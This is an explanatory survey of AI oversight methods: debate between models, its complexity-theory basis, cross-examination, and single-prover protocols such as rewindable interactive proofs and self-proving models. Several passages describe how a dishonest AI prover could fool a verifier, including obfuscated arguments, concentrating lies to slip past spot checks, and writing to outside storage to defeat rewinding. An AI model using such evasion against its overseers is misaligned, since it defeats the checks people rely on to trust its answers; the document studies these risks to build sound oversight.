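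Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters about the two places, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob would have won.

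The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, too large for a person to read. A debate follows one path through the tree. Irving and colleagues argue that the path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each steers towards the points that help it most. They compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

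AI debate differs from competitive debating between people in two ways. Both AI debaters may argue for the truth, whereas organisers assign the sides in human debates. Human debaters also lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but an AI debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, because a short debate could not otherwise settle a long argument.

Some questions will be too hard to settle within the limit. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. For example, Alice might say that a game will last too long to resolve in a 100-move debate. The two then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins in that time, he has refuted her.

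The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In their first small experiment, with images of handwritten digits, the honest side had the advantage. If the claim holds, they hope each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that a model can learn something close to this strategy by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned Go. They also hope the resulting model will be about as capable as one trained without safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason not to use debate.

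### A ladder from P to PSPACE

To see how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They asked which problems the judge could decide after a given number of statements, and matched each number to a way of training models.

| Statements | Question that the debate settles | Class | Training method |
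|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does the judge accept the claim unaided? | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Is there a statement that makes the judge accept? | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Is there a statement that makes the judge accept, whatever the reply? | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | The same, with n alternating statements | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | The same, with a number of statements that grows with the question | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

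In supervised learning, the model imitates answers that people have worked out, so it can't go far beyond what they know. In reinforcement learning, the model searches for answers that people approve of, and it may find some that they could not have found themselves. A person still has to recognise a good answer, just as a verifier has to check an NP certificate.

Σ₂P contains problems such as deciding whether a logical formula has an equivalent with at most 50 symbols. Alice writes down such a formula. Bob looks for a setting of the variables that makes the two formulas differ, and the judge evaluates both for that setting. The judge can't try every setting, but can accept Alice's formula if Bob finds no counterexample, provided that Bob would have found one if it existed. Theorists call the levels with a fixed number of statements the *polynomial hierarchy*. They believe that each level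 is larger than the one below, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues described the ladder as an analogy and did not expect practical models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argued that the judge's weakness need not limit the models. If debate works, the limits come from how capable the models are and how well people can train them.

### Counting primes with a liar

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some large limit. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, although there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she has miscounted.

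| Round | Alice's counts | Bob picks | True count for Bob's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 from 13 to 14, none from 15 to 16 | 13 to 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 is prime, 14 is prime | 14 | 0 |

In each round, the judge checks that Alice's counts add up (4 + 3 = 7 in the first). At the end, the judge checks whether 14 is prime. It is 2 × 7, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but two true counts can't add up to a false total, so Bob always has a false count to pick. If Alice had said 6 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to pick and could not have won.

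For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, this debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. Computing the answer directly would take about 10¹⁵ steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite.

Chang and colleagues' halving protocol has the same structure, but their lone verifier picks a half at random each time. A judge who did that here would reach the number 14 only once in 16 tries on average. Bob knows which half is false, so he finds the lie every time.

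Debaters can settle the outcome of a long simulation in the same way. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. This works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is very improbable. Fixing the random numbers as part of the question would make the simulation deterministic again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical models could learn to play the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

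### Why the theorem needs no polynomials

The main theorem in *AI safety via debate* is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. Researchers write this as DEBATE = PSPACE. The result resembles IP = PSPACE, but its proof doesn't depend on that theorem and takes only a few lines.

The proof uses the quantified formulas to which Stockmeyer and Meyer had reduced every problem in PSPACE. Alice, who claims that the formula is true, chooses the value of each "there is" variable, and Bob chooses the value of each "for every" variable. They choose in the order the variables appear. Take the formula "for every x there is a y such that x or y". Bob chooses x, then Alice makes y true and wins. If the formula is "for every x and every y, x or y", Bob makes both variables false and wins. In general, Alice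 can force a win exactly when the formula is true. The judge only has to evaluate "x or y" for the true or false values that the players chose, whereas the verifier in sum-check had to evaluate the same formula at (5, 7).

Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can determine who wins any such debate by trying every line of play in turn, as it can for Hex. Debates of polynomial length therefore settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

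This equivalence dates from 1981, when Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, studied machines whose computations can switch between "there is" and "for every". They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes the result as a contest between two all-powerful players who argue for polynomially many rounds, as in the debate game, but before a polynomial-time referee instead of a human judge.

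An interactive proof can be seen as a debate in which coin tosses replace Bob. In 1985 Christos Papadimitriou studied such "games against nature", in which Alice can win with probability at least 1/2 if her claim is true and less than 1/2 if it is false. He proved that these games also capture exactly PSPACE. But the two probabilities may be so close that the referee couldn't tell which case holds after any feasible number of repetitions. Babai's Arthur–Merlin games require a clear gap between them. Theorists needed polynomials to reach PSPACE with that gap and without an opponent.

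PSPACE is also the class of problems that a recursive procedure of polynomial depth can solve. Irving and colleagues connect this description with *amplification*, an alignment method they were trying to understand when they came up with debate. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers into a new training example. The person therefore has to think of the right subquestions, whereas in a debate the opponent looks for the weak point. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best of a thousand in two statements, but amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons.

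### Competing provers before AI debate

By 2018, theorists had been studying verifiers who listen to rival provers for 30 years. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1988) describes a weak verifier who consults an all-powerful oracle over lines that a saboteur can tamper with. If some of the true messages get through, a deterministic verifier can solve every problem in PSPACE, and private coins would not let it solve any others. A year later, Shamir proved that a single prover, with no opponent, is enough for PSPACE.

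Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues used the word "debate" for such contests in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), first presented in 1993. They imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates, and proved that the right format lets the voter identify the winner with high probability. The voter needs only a few coin tosses and a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. Such debates can still decide every problem in PSPACE.

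In their format, the players argue about a quantified formula. In every round, a player writes down a growing part of its strategy, including its replies to all the moves the opponent has tried so far, so changing an earlier reply contradicts the record. The verifier reads the last two rounds. If they agree on a complete line of play, the verifier checks who won. Otherwise, a player has stalled or cheated, and the verifier reads two random neighbouring rounds from earlier in the debate to find out who.

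Condon and colleagues show that for a formula with n variables, a dishonest first player can pass this check in at most n − 1 places. In a debate of g rounds, the verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). With 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, this is just under 10 per cent, although the verifier reads only four rounds. Error-correcting codes then reduce what the verifier must read from a few whole rounds to a few bits.

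Irving and colleagues have a similar aim for questions about material too large for a person to examine, such as an image of ten billion pixels or the whole internet. The debaters state their answers and then show the judge small pieces of the material. This works only if the debaters cannot forge the pieces.

Other theorists let the verifier talk to each player in private, so that neither knows everything the other has heard. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved that one round of such questioning gives PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds give EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor showed that the games reach NEXP if the player who argues for "yes" cannot remember its earlier moves.

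Competing provers also have practical uses. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed *refereed delegation of computation*, in which a client with a weak computer hires several servers to run the same program. The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest. If two servers disagree, the client compares their intermediate states, repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until one step is left, and runs that step itself. Some blockchain systems resolve disputes similarly. To save money, they process transactions outside the main chain and post only the results there. Anyone can challenge a result, and a program on the main chain acts as referee while the two sides narrow their dispute to a single instruction. Every step of a computer program has exactly one correct outcome, but arguments in ordinary language can rarely be divided into such steps.

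In AI debate, as in the 1985 papers of Goldwasser, Micali, Rackoff and Babai, a weak party questions a powerful one that it does not trust. The game, in which two opponents alternate moves before a final verdict, comes from the work on alternation, and so does the theorem. *AI safety via debate* takes the theorem from a textbook by Michael Sipser and cites none of the papers on interactive proofs or competing provers. The theorem also does not use the randomness that protects the verifier in an interactive proof.

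As a result, the judge in a debate is protected from a lie only if the other debater is willing and able to expose it, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof rejects false claims with high probability even if every prover lies.

### Judges who can only answer questions

Irving's main argument for accepting this weaker protection concerns human judges. While at the UK AI Security Institute, he proposed the "relativisation heuristic", under which a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be useful for AI safety. In most of the situations that worry safety researchers, the verifier is a person or relies on human judgement. A proof has to treat that judgement as an oracle, because we can ask a person questions but can't write the person down as a logical formula, or turn that formula into a polynomial and evaluate it.

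DEBATE = PSPACE passes this test. If the formula contains queries to an oracle, the players still choose only true or false values, so the judge can make the queries and evaluate the formula as before. The claim that Chang and colleagues used against single provers shows how debate differs. Suppose Alice claims that a random oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the 100-bit strings. Bob asks her whether the number is odd or even among the strings that begin with 0, and among those that begin with 1. If her claim is false, one of these answers is false too, and Bob picks that half. After 100 rounds, one string remains, and the judge queries it.

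Both debaters need to know how the oracle would answer, so in practice they have to predict the human judge. Adding a second prover also doesn't make every result relativise. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that Feige and Kilian's proof for EXP uses the same polynomial method as IP = PSPACE, so the proof does not carry over to a judge who can only answer questions.

Irving presented the rule as a heuristic for several reasons. He had not defined exactly which results count as non-relativising. Methods that don't relativise are often more powerful, so he would welcome a way to apply one to human judgement. The rule also doesn't cover cases where a checker more precise than a person is available. Even a result that passes the rule may be useless in practice, because the oracle represents only the judge's intuition, and the debaters may have intuitions of their own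 that they can't explain. Later work on debate adds a second oracle to represent the debaters' intuitions.

### Cross-examination

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a stronger form of debate in 2020. In *cross-examination*, a debater can ask its opponent a series of questions, and the opponent must answer each one without seeing its other answers. This is possible because we can run an AI model many times from the same starting point, whereas a human witness remembers what she has just said.

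This raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough for the earlier map of 2¹⁰⁰ towns, whose roads a short program computes. In an ordinary debate, Bob might ask for the colours of two neighbouring towns. Alice would remember the colour she gave the first and choose a different one for the second, even if no valid colouring exists.

Under cross-examination, Bob puts the two questions to separate copies of Alice. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so their answers have to come from a colouring that is already fixed. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring has at least one road that joins two towns of the same colour. Bob finds such a road and asks about the towns at its ends. The judge runs the program to confirm that the road exists, and needs to look at only two entries of the colouring to see that the colours match.

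Babai, Fortnow and Lund also reached NEXP by preventing provers from adapting their answers, but their two provers may have agreed on a false story in advance. Their verifier has to find the error without help, which requires polynomials. In cross-examination, Bob finds the error, so the result holds with any oracle. This assumes that Bob wants to expose Alice and knows where to look.

For each class of problems, Irving's table of these results gives the provers that are enough when the proof can use polynomials and those that are enough when the verifier relies on an oracle.

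| Class | With polynomials | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but cannot communicate | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two provers who may collude and who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

RE contains every problem for which some program eventually confirms each "yes" answer, however long that takes. One example is whether a given program ever stops. Irving included the last row mostly for fun, since no real computer has unlimited internal memory.

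### From optimal play to trained models

All of these theorems assume optimal play, so the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began by asking what training actually produces. UK AISI describes its initial focus as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems, combining theory about the equilibria of training with evidence from experiments. Scalable oversight refers to methods, including debate, by which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system.

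Resolution treats debate as one of several approaches that might fail. It hopes to prove that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. The proofs would rest on assumptions about the training process, because Resolution does not expect to prove this for neural networks themselves. Its founders acknowledge that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

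In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving said that nobody can yet prove that any scalable oversight method would work for a superintelligent model, even in a simplified setting. He also said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while people can debate for hours, so he doubts that experiments with these models reveal much about debates between superintelligent ones. The obstacle he described in most detail was the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many plausible parts that neither debater can find the flaw.

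## The case for a single untrusted prover

A judge who can't spot a lie in a debate depends on the other debater to expose it. Some cryptographers think this is too much to rely on. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that debate needs training that gives both models a reason to debate properly, models that are equally capable, and at least one model that tells the truth. The last condition worries them most because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left as an empirical question. Guan and colleagues add that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

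Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, is an author of both papers, and the UK AISI's alignment project helped fund them. Both papers aim to restore the 1985 guarantee that the verifier rejects false claims whatever the prover does. They also follow Irving's relativisation heuristic, so their proofs have to work when the verifier can only question a human judge or look things up in a database. No such proof can cover every computation, so the papers look for kinds of computation for which such proofs exist.

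### Provers without magic

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2015) considers a client with a weak computer who pays for a long computation, as in refereed delegation, but hires only one server. The interactive proofs of the 1980s are of little use to this client because even an honest prover may need exponential time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built proofs that a real server could give, and first presented the result in 2008.

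Theorists call an interactive proof **doubly efficient** if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum called the polynomial-time prover a "muggle", after the people without magic in Harry Potter. The verifier will catch a cheating prover with high probability, even if it has unlimited computing power.

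The method applies sum-check to a circuit, a diagram that breaks a computation into simple operations such as "and" and "or". The operations form layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. The prover begins with a claim about the output. Each run of sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the next layer down, at a random point. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim itself. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, called the *depth*, and hardly at all with the number of operations. For example, adding up a million numbers in pairs takes nearly a million additions but only 20 layers.

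Researchers have trained "self-proving" models to supply proofs of this kind along with their answers. The method does not work if one of the operations is "ask a person", because sum-check needs a polynomial for every operation.

### When the output hinges on every answer

A *succinct argument* is a proof that the verifier can check with much less work than doing the computation, and that holds against cheating provers limited to polynomial time. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no succinct argument exists for computations that query a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier interact.

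Chen and colleagues explain the result with computations whose output is wrong if even one oracle answer is wrong. One example is Chang and colleagues' question of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Suppose the computation covers only a million answers. If a cheating prover misreports one at random, a verifier that makes 1,000 queries catches the lie with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

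This computation is small enough for an ordinary server, and a cheating prover needs no more computing power than an honest one, so assuming that cheating provers are weak doesn't help. Succinct arguments do exist for some other kinds of oracle, such as oracles that attach a digital signature to each answer.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by excluding computations that are this sensitive to wrong answers. They call a computation **ε-robust** if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change which questions are asked later, but the definition doesn't count those changes as errors. A recorded answer is wrong only if it differs from the one the oracle would give to the recorded question.

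Suppose a computation uses a human judge's answers to a million questions, and its output can change only if more than one-eighth of those answers are wrong. To defend a false output, a prover must then record more than 125,000 false answers. The verifier picks recorded answers at random and asks the judge the same questions. Each check misses the false answers with probability below 7/8, so the chance that 35 checks all miss is below (7/8)³⁵, or about 0.93 per cent. With 70 checks it falls below 0.01 per cent. The same number of checks would be enough for a billion questions, because only the fraction of false answers matters.

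Spot checks alone don't prove that the output is correct. The verifier must also confirm that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output, although it has no time to run the computation on them. The prover must also be unable to change its records once the verifier reveals which entries it has picked.

Chen and colleagues check that the output follows from the records with an **interactive proof of proximity**, which Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. It lets a verifier check a claim about a long list while reading only a few entries, but the guarantee is weaker. The verifier will probably reject a list if many entries would have to change to make the claim true, but it may accept one if only a few would.

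This weaker guarantee is enough because the computation is robust. Suppose the prover claims "yes" when the correct output is "no", and consider the list of all the computation's questions with their true answers. By robustness, any list that would lead to "yes" differs from this one in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the proof of proximity fails.

The verifier doesn't have the true list, so at the end of the proof it asks the prover for the few entries it needs. The prover may lie about these, so the verifier asks the oracle each question and compares the answers. It must also check that the prover hasn't replaced a hard question with an easy one. If the input alone determines all the questions, the verifier can check this with a doubly efficient proof, because the questions can be worked out without the oracle.

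### Checksums for questions that depend on answers

More often, an answer determines what to ask next. A lawyer who finds a liability clause in a contract will ask different questions from one who doesn't. To check that a second-stage question is the right one, the verifier needs to know the first-stage answers. It could run another proof of proximity on those, but that would guarantee only that the question follows from *some* list of answers close to the true one. The final output is robust to a few changed answers, but the second-stage questions may not be. One changed answer at the first stage might alter all of them, so the prover could choose whichever nearby list suited it best.

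Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each stage's list at the start. The checksum is a short summary that differs between any two different lists close to the true one. Suppose the true answers are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the prover may change one of them. The checksum is the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry times its position, which here are 3 and 10. Changing the first answer gives 4 and 11, while changing the fourth gives 4 and 14. Once the prover has sent 4 and 11, only one nearby list fits, and the prover has to answer every later question from that list.

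Once the lists are fixed this way, the verifier works backwards from the last stage to the first, using one proof of proximity per stage. The input alone determines the first-stage questions, so a doubly efficient proof can check them.

### Hashes and low-degree oracles

The protocol becomes much more efficient if the cheating prover is limited to polynomial time, because the verifier can then use cryptography. The prover arranges its list in a *hash tree*, which condenses it into one short string. The prover can later reveal any entry and show that it belongs to the tree, but it can't feasibly pass off a different entry as the original. The prover then uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that it knows a list that matches the string and leads to the claimed output. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random (16 for ε = 1/8) and checks them with the oracle. Chen and colleagues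 show that the total chance of accepting a false claim is at most one half, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

They also give a protocol for computations that need not be robust, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that lists the questions, with G(1) the first, G(2) the second and so on, and to a polynomial F that lists the answers in the same order. It proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random number u and uses a single query to check that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u).

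For example, suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation queries it on 2, 4 and 6. Then G(i) = 2i and F(i) = 4i². A prover that wants to claim 17 instead of 16 as the second answer could commit to 4i² − (i − 1)(i − 3), which gives the right answers to the other two queries. If the verifier picks u = 10, this polynomial gives 34, while the oracle's answer to G(10) = 20 is 97. In this example the protocol allows F a degree of at most 6, so a false F could match the correct values at no more than 6 of the 101 points. With a realistic modulus, the chance of picking such a point is negligible.

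The table compares the four protocols. Here ℓ is the number of questions in the computation, D is the depth of its circuit, and n is the length of the input. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1/2^σ. The entries leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of each question.

| Computation | Cheating provers it guards against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time |
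|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | All | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, questions in d stages that depend on earlier answers | All | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, questions in any number of stages | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 | n |

The protocols in the first two rows reduce the number of questions for the judge but don't always reduce computing time. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1/8, the term εℓD is 12.5 million. A computation that tolerates errors in an eighth of its answers also tolerates errors in one ten-thousandth of them, so the verifier can set ε to 1/10,000. This reduces εℓD to 10,000 but raises the number of questions for the judge from 8σ to 10,000σ.

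Chen and colleagues propose the low-degree protocol for databases, because every database has a low-degree polynomial that agrees with it on real queries. But the verifier must evaluate this polynomial at a random point. In general, that takes a calculation over the entire database, so someone the verifier trusts would have to do it. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. For human judgement, robustness is the more relevant condition.

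### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues noticed that cryptographers usually assume the prover runs on a stranger's computer, whereas an AI developer runs the model on its own machines. The developer can save the model's state mid-conversation, ask a question, then restore the state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first. In a **rewindable interactive proof**, the verifier rewinds the prover this way to catch it lying. The zero-knowledge proofs of 1985 also use rewinding, but there the simulator rewinds the verifier to produce a fake conversation.

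Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination also relies on a model's inability to see its other answers, but it needs an opponent who knows what to ask. Here the verifier asks the questions itself, and picks them at random. The protocol for robust computations goes as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records the oracle's answers and the result of every operation. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in a large share of their symbols. It keeps the encoded record instead of sending it.
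2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. Through further messages and a few symbols of the record, the verifier checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. It restores the prover to the matching saved state before asking for each symbol.
4. The verifier picks oracle questions at random, recovers them and their recorded answers from the encoded record, and compares the answers with the oracle's.

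The prover always answers from the same saved state, so its reply to any question is fixed, as if it had written down the whole record in advance. The verifier therefore needs neither a hash tree nor a second prover. Two provers in separate rooms could achieve a similar effect, but the general conversion to two provers guarantees a much lower chance of catching a false claim. If the rewinding verifier asks 100 questions and catches a false claim with probability 2/3, the two-prover version is only guaranteed to catch it with probability 2/300.

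In the basic version, the verifier checks (ln 6)/ε random answers (15 for ε = 1/8) and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. The verifier reads the circuit once in advance. Apart from logarithmic factors, its running time after that depends only on ε and the length of the input and output, not on the size or depth of the circuit. The honest prover's running time is proportional to the size of the computation.

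The guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues consider this independence an advantage because AI systems may soon overturn some of these assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve.

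However, the guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can rewind. Guan and colleagues stress that it fails if a cheating prover can use storage outside the saved state. A model that could write to a file on another machine might record each question there, read the file after the verifier rewound the model, and adjust its next answer. The developer therefore has to isolate the model completely. The developer also has to save the model's source of randomness with the rest of its state.

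### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues used in 2018. For the oracle, they trained a classifier with the same design as the judge in the 2018 experiment. It sees only six pixels of an image and names the digit, and it was right for 59.4 per cent of random choices of six pixels. The computation queried the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image, each time on whether the digit was, say, a 5, and output "yes" if more than half of the answers were "yes".

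They ran this on 50 images, with between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) questions per image. A few images had too few different sets of pixels for the largest sizes. At every size, the median image would have needed about 30 per cent of its answers changed before any output changed. The verifier asked the oracle a median of 74 to 80 questions, typically 76. With that many checks, the chance of missing every false answer is less than 1 in 2 trillion.

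The verifier also saved computing time, but only on computations with more than about seven million questions. At 67 million, it took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. Guan and colleagues had worked out the classifier's answers in advance, so each one took only a table lookup. If each answer had required a person or a large model, the verifier would have saved time on much smaller computations.

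The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but on a task that doesn't need it. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 76 sets of pixels. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and their test computations did neither. They also used only the first 50 images for which the smallest computation gave the right digit and tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They picked the pixels at random, whereas in the 2018 experiment rival debaters chose them.

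Guan and colleagues used Flock, a recent proof system of the kind that blockchains rely on, for a speed comparison. Flock proves that a server has correctly computed a standard hash function many times. The researchers kept the core of Flock's proof and replaced its cryptography with rewinding, which made the prover about 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest test, the prover took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

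Part of this gain comes from a lower security level. A prover that faces Flock's ordinary verifier can retry in private until it finds a false proof that works, so Flock is designed so that this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A rewindable prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, so Guan and colleagues accepted an error of about 1 in 2⁴². The comparison also uses a computation without an oracle, because no other protocol for computations with oracles has been implemented. Finally, the protocol doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, but the verifier restores the prover before every query, and with a large model each restore means copying a lot of data.

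### Tasks where one mistake is enough

Whether this helps with AI oversight depends on which tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that changes with a handful of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy could make many other tasks robust. For example, one could rephrase each question, or ask several people and take the majority answer.

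Their own opening example shows how hard this may be. A model writes a long legal contract, and the overseer wants to know whether every passage is correct. Suppose one of the 400 passages is bad. That passage alone makes the answer no, but 35 random checks would have a less than 9 per cent chance of finding it.

Asking more people doesn't solve this. With five people per passage there are 2,000 answers, and three false ones are enough to get the bad passage through. A dishonest prover then has to falsify only 0.15 per cent of the answers, down from 0.25 per cent with one person per passage. To find one of the three with 99 per cent probability, the verifier would have to check nearly 1,600 answers. The protocol has to protect against a prover that puts all its lies in one passage, and a majority vote only protects against people's occasional mistakes.

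A better form of redundancy would spread each mistake over many questions. One could ask people whether a random half of the contract contains an error, and reject the contract if more than a quarter of the answers are yes. A single bad passage changes the correct answer to about half of these questions, so the prover would have to falsify about a quarter of all the answers, and 17 checks would very probably catch it. But each check requires reading 200 passages, so 17 checks take more work than reading the whole contract eight times. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theory, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

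Many safety questions resemble the contract. A million-line program is unsafe if one line opens a back door, and a chain of reasoning fails if one step is false. At the other extreme, a verifier can check whether most of a model's replies are polite by sampling them, without a prover. The single-prover protocols are most useful between these extremes, for tasks that combine many judgements in a complicated way but don't depend on just a few of them. Sorting thousands of documents by topic and then comparing the groups might be such a task.

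The protocols also require someone to write down the computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of records and decides which laws a company has broken. Before a verifier could check the decision, someone would have to specify which questions an expert should answer about which pages, and how the answers combine into a verdict. The debate theorems also start from a written formula, but in practice the debaters choose which points to raise.

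Chen and colleagues list this among their open problems. Their verifier knows how to do the task but is too weak to carry it out, whereas overseers may have to check work that nobody knows how to do. The model could propose its own breakdown of the task, but the overseer would then have to judge whether that breakdown answers the original question, and spot checks of the individual answers can't show whether it does.

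## The case for training the prover and the verifier

To use a single-prover protocol, someone has to write down the computation and work out how to check it. Other researchers hope that neural networks can learn to do this. In the most cautious version, only the prover learns, and it has to convince a verifier that people wrote. In more ambitious versions, the verifier learns too. This extends the method to tasks that nobody can specify exactly, but we lose the proof that the verifier will catch every kind of cheating.

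### A fixed verifier and a prover that learns

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows the model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but he can't tell from an average whether 42 is right. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the model might explain a wrong answer persuasively. He would be better off if the model could prove its answer to a program he trusts.

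They call a model that can do this *self-proving*. The model gives an answer, and the program then puts questions to the model and accepts or rejects the answer. Two numbers describe how well this works:

- The **soundness error** s is the highest probability with which any prover can get the program to accept a wrong answer, even if the prover knows the program's code.
- The **verifiability** β is the probability that the model convinces the program when the question comes at random from a given distribution.

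Soundness holds in every case because it depends only on the program, which people can analyse before any model exists. But verifiability depends on what the model has learned. The honest prover in a classical proof system can prove every true claim, but no training method reproduces that prover exactly. The classical theorems don't establish how often an almost honest prover succeeds, so researchers can only measure the model's success rate on typical questions. If training goes badly, the user gets fewer proven answers, but a wrong answer is no more likely to pass.

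A model with verifiability β is right with probability at least β − s, because the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. If the program accepts 96 per cent of a model's answers and s is 1 per cent, at least 95 per cent of the answers are correct.

Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. If the honest prover is efficient, as in a doubly efficient proof, one can run it to produce these records. Otherwise it may be possible to work backwards. For example, factoring p − 1 is hard for a large prime p, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning works under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. In their bound, the number of records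 needed grows with the square of the proof length.

In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This method does not need transcripts, but starting with them helps because a model that never produces an acceptable proof has nothing to learn from. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of this method.

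They tested both methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. The model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer with two more whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6 and the coefficients can be 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so the soundness error is zero. An answer of 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30. An answer of 3 would fail because adding multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6, so no coefficients would work.

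| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
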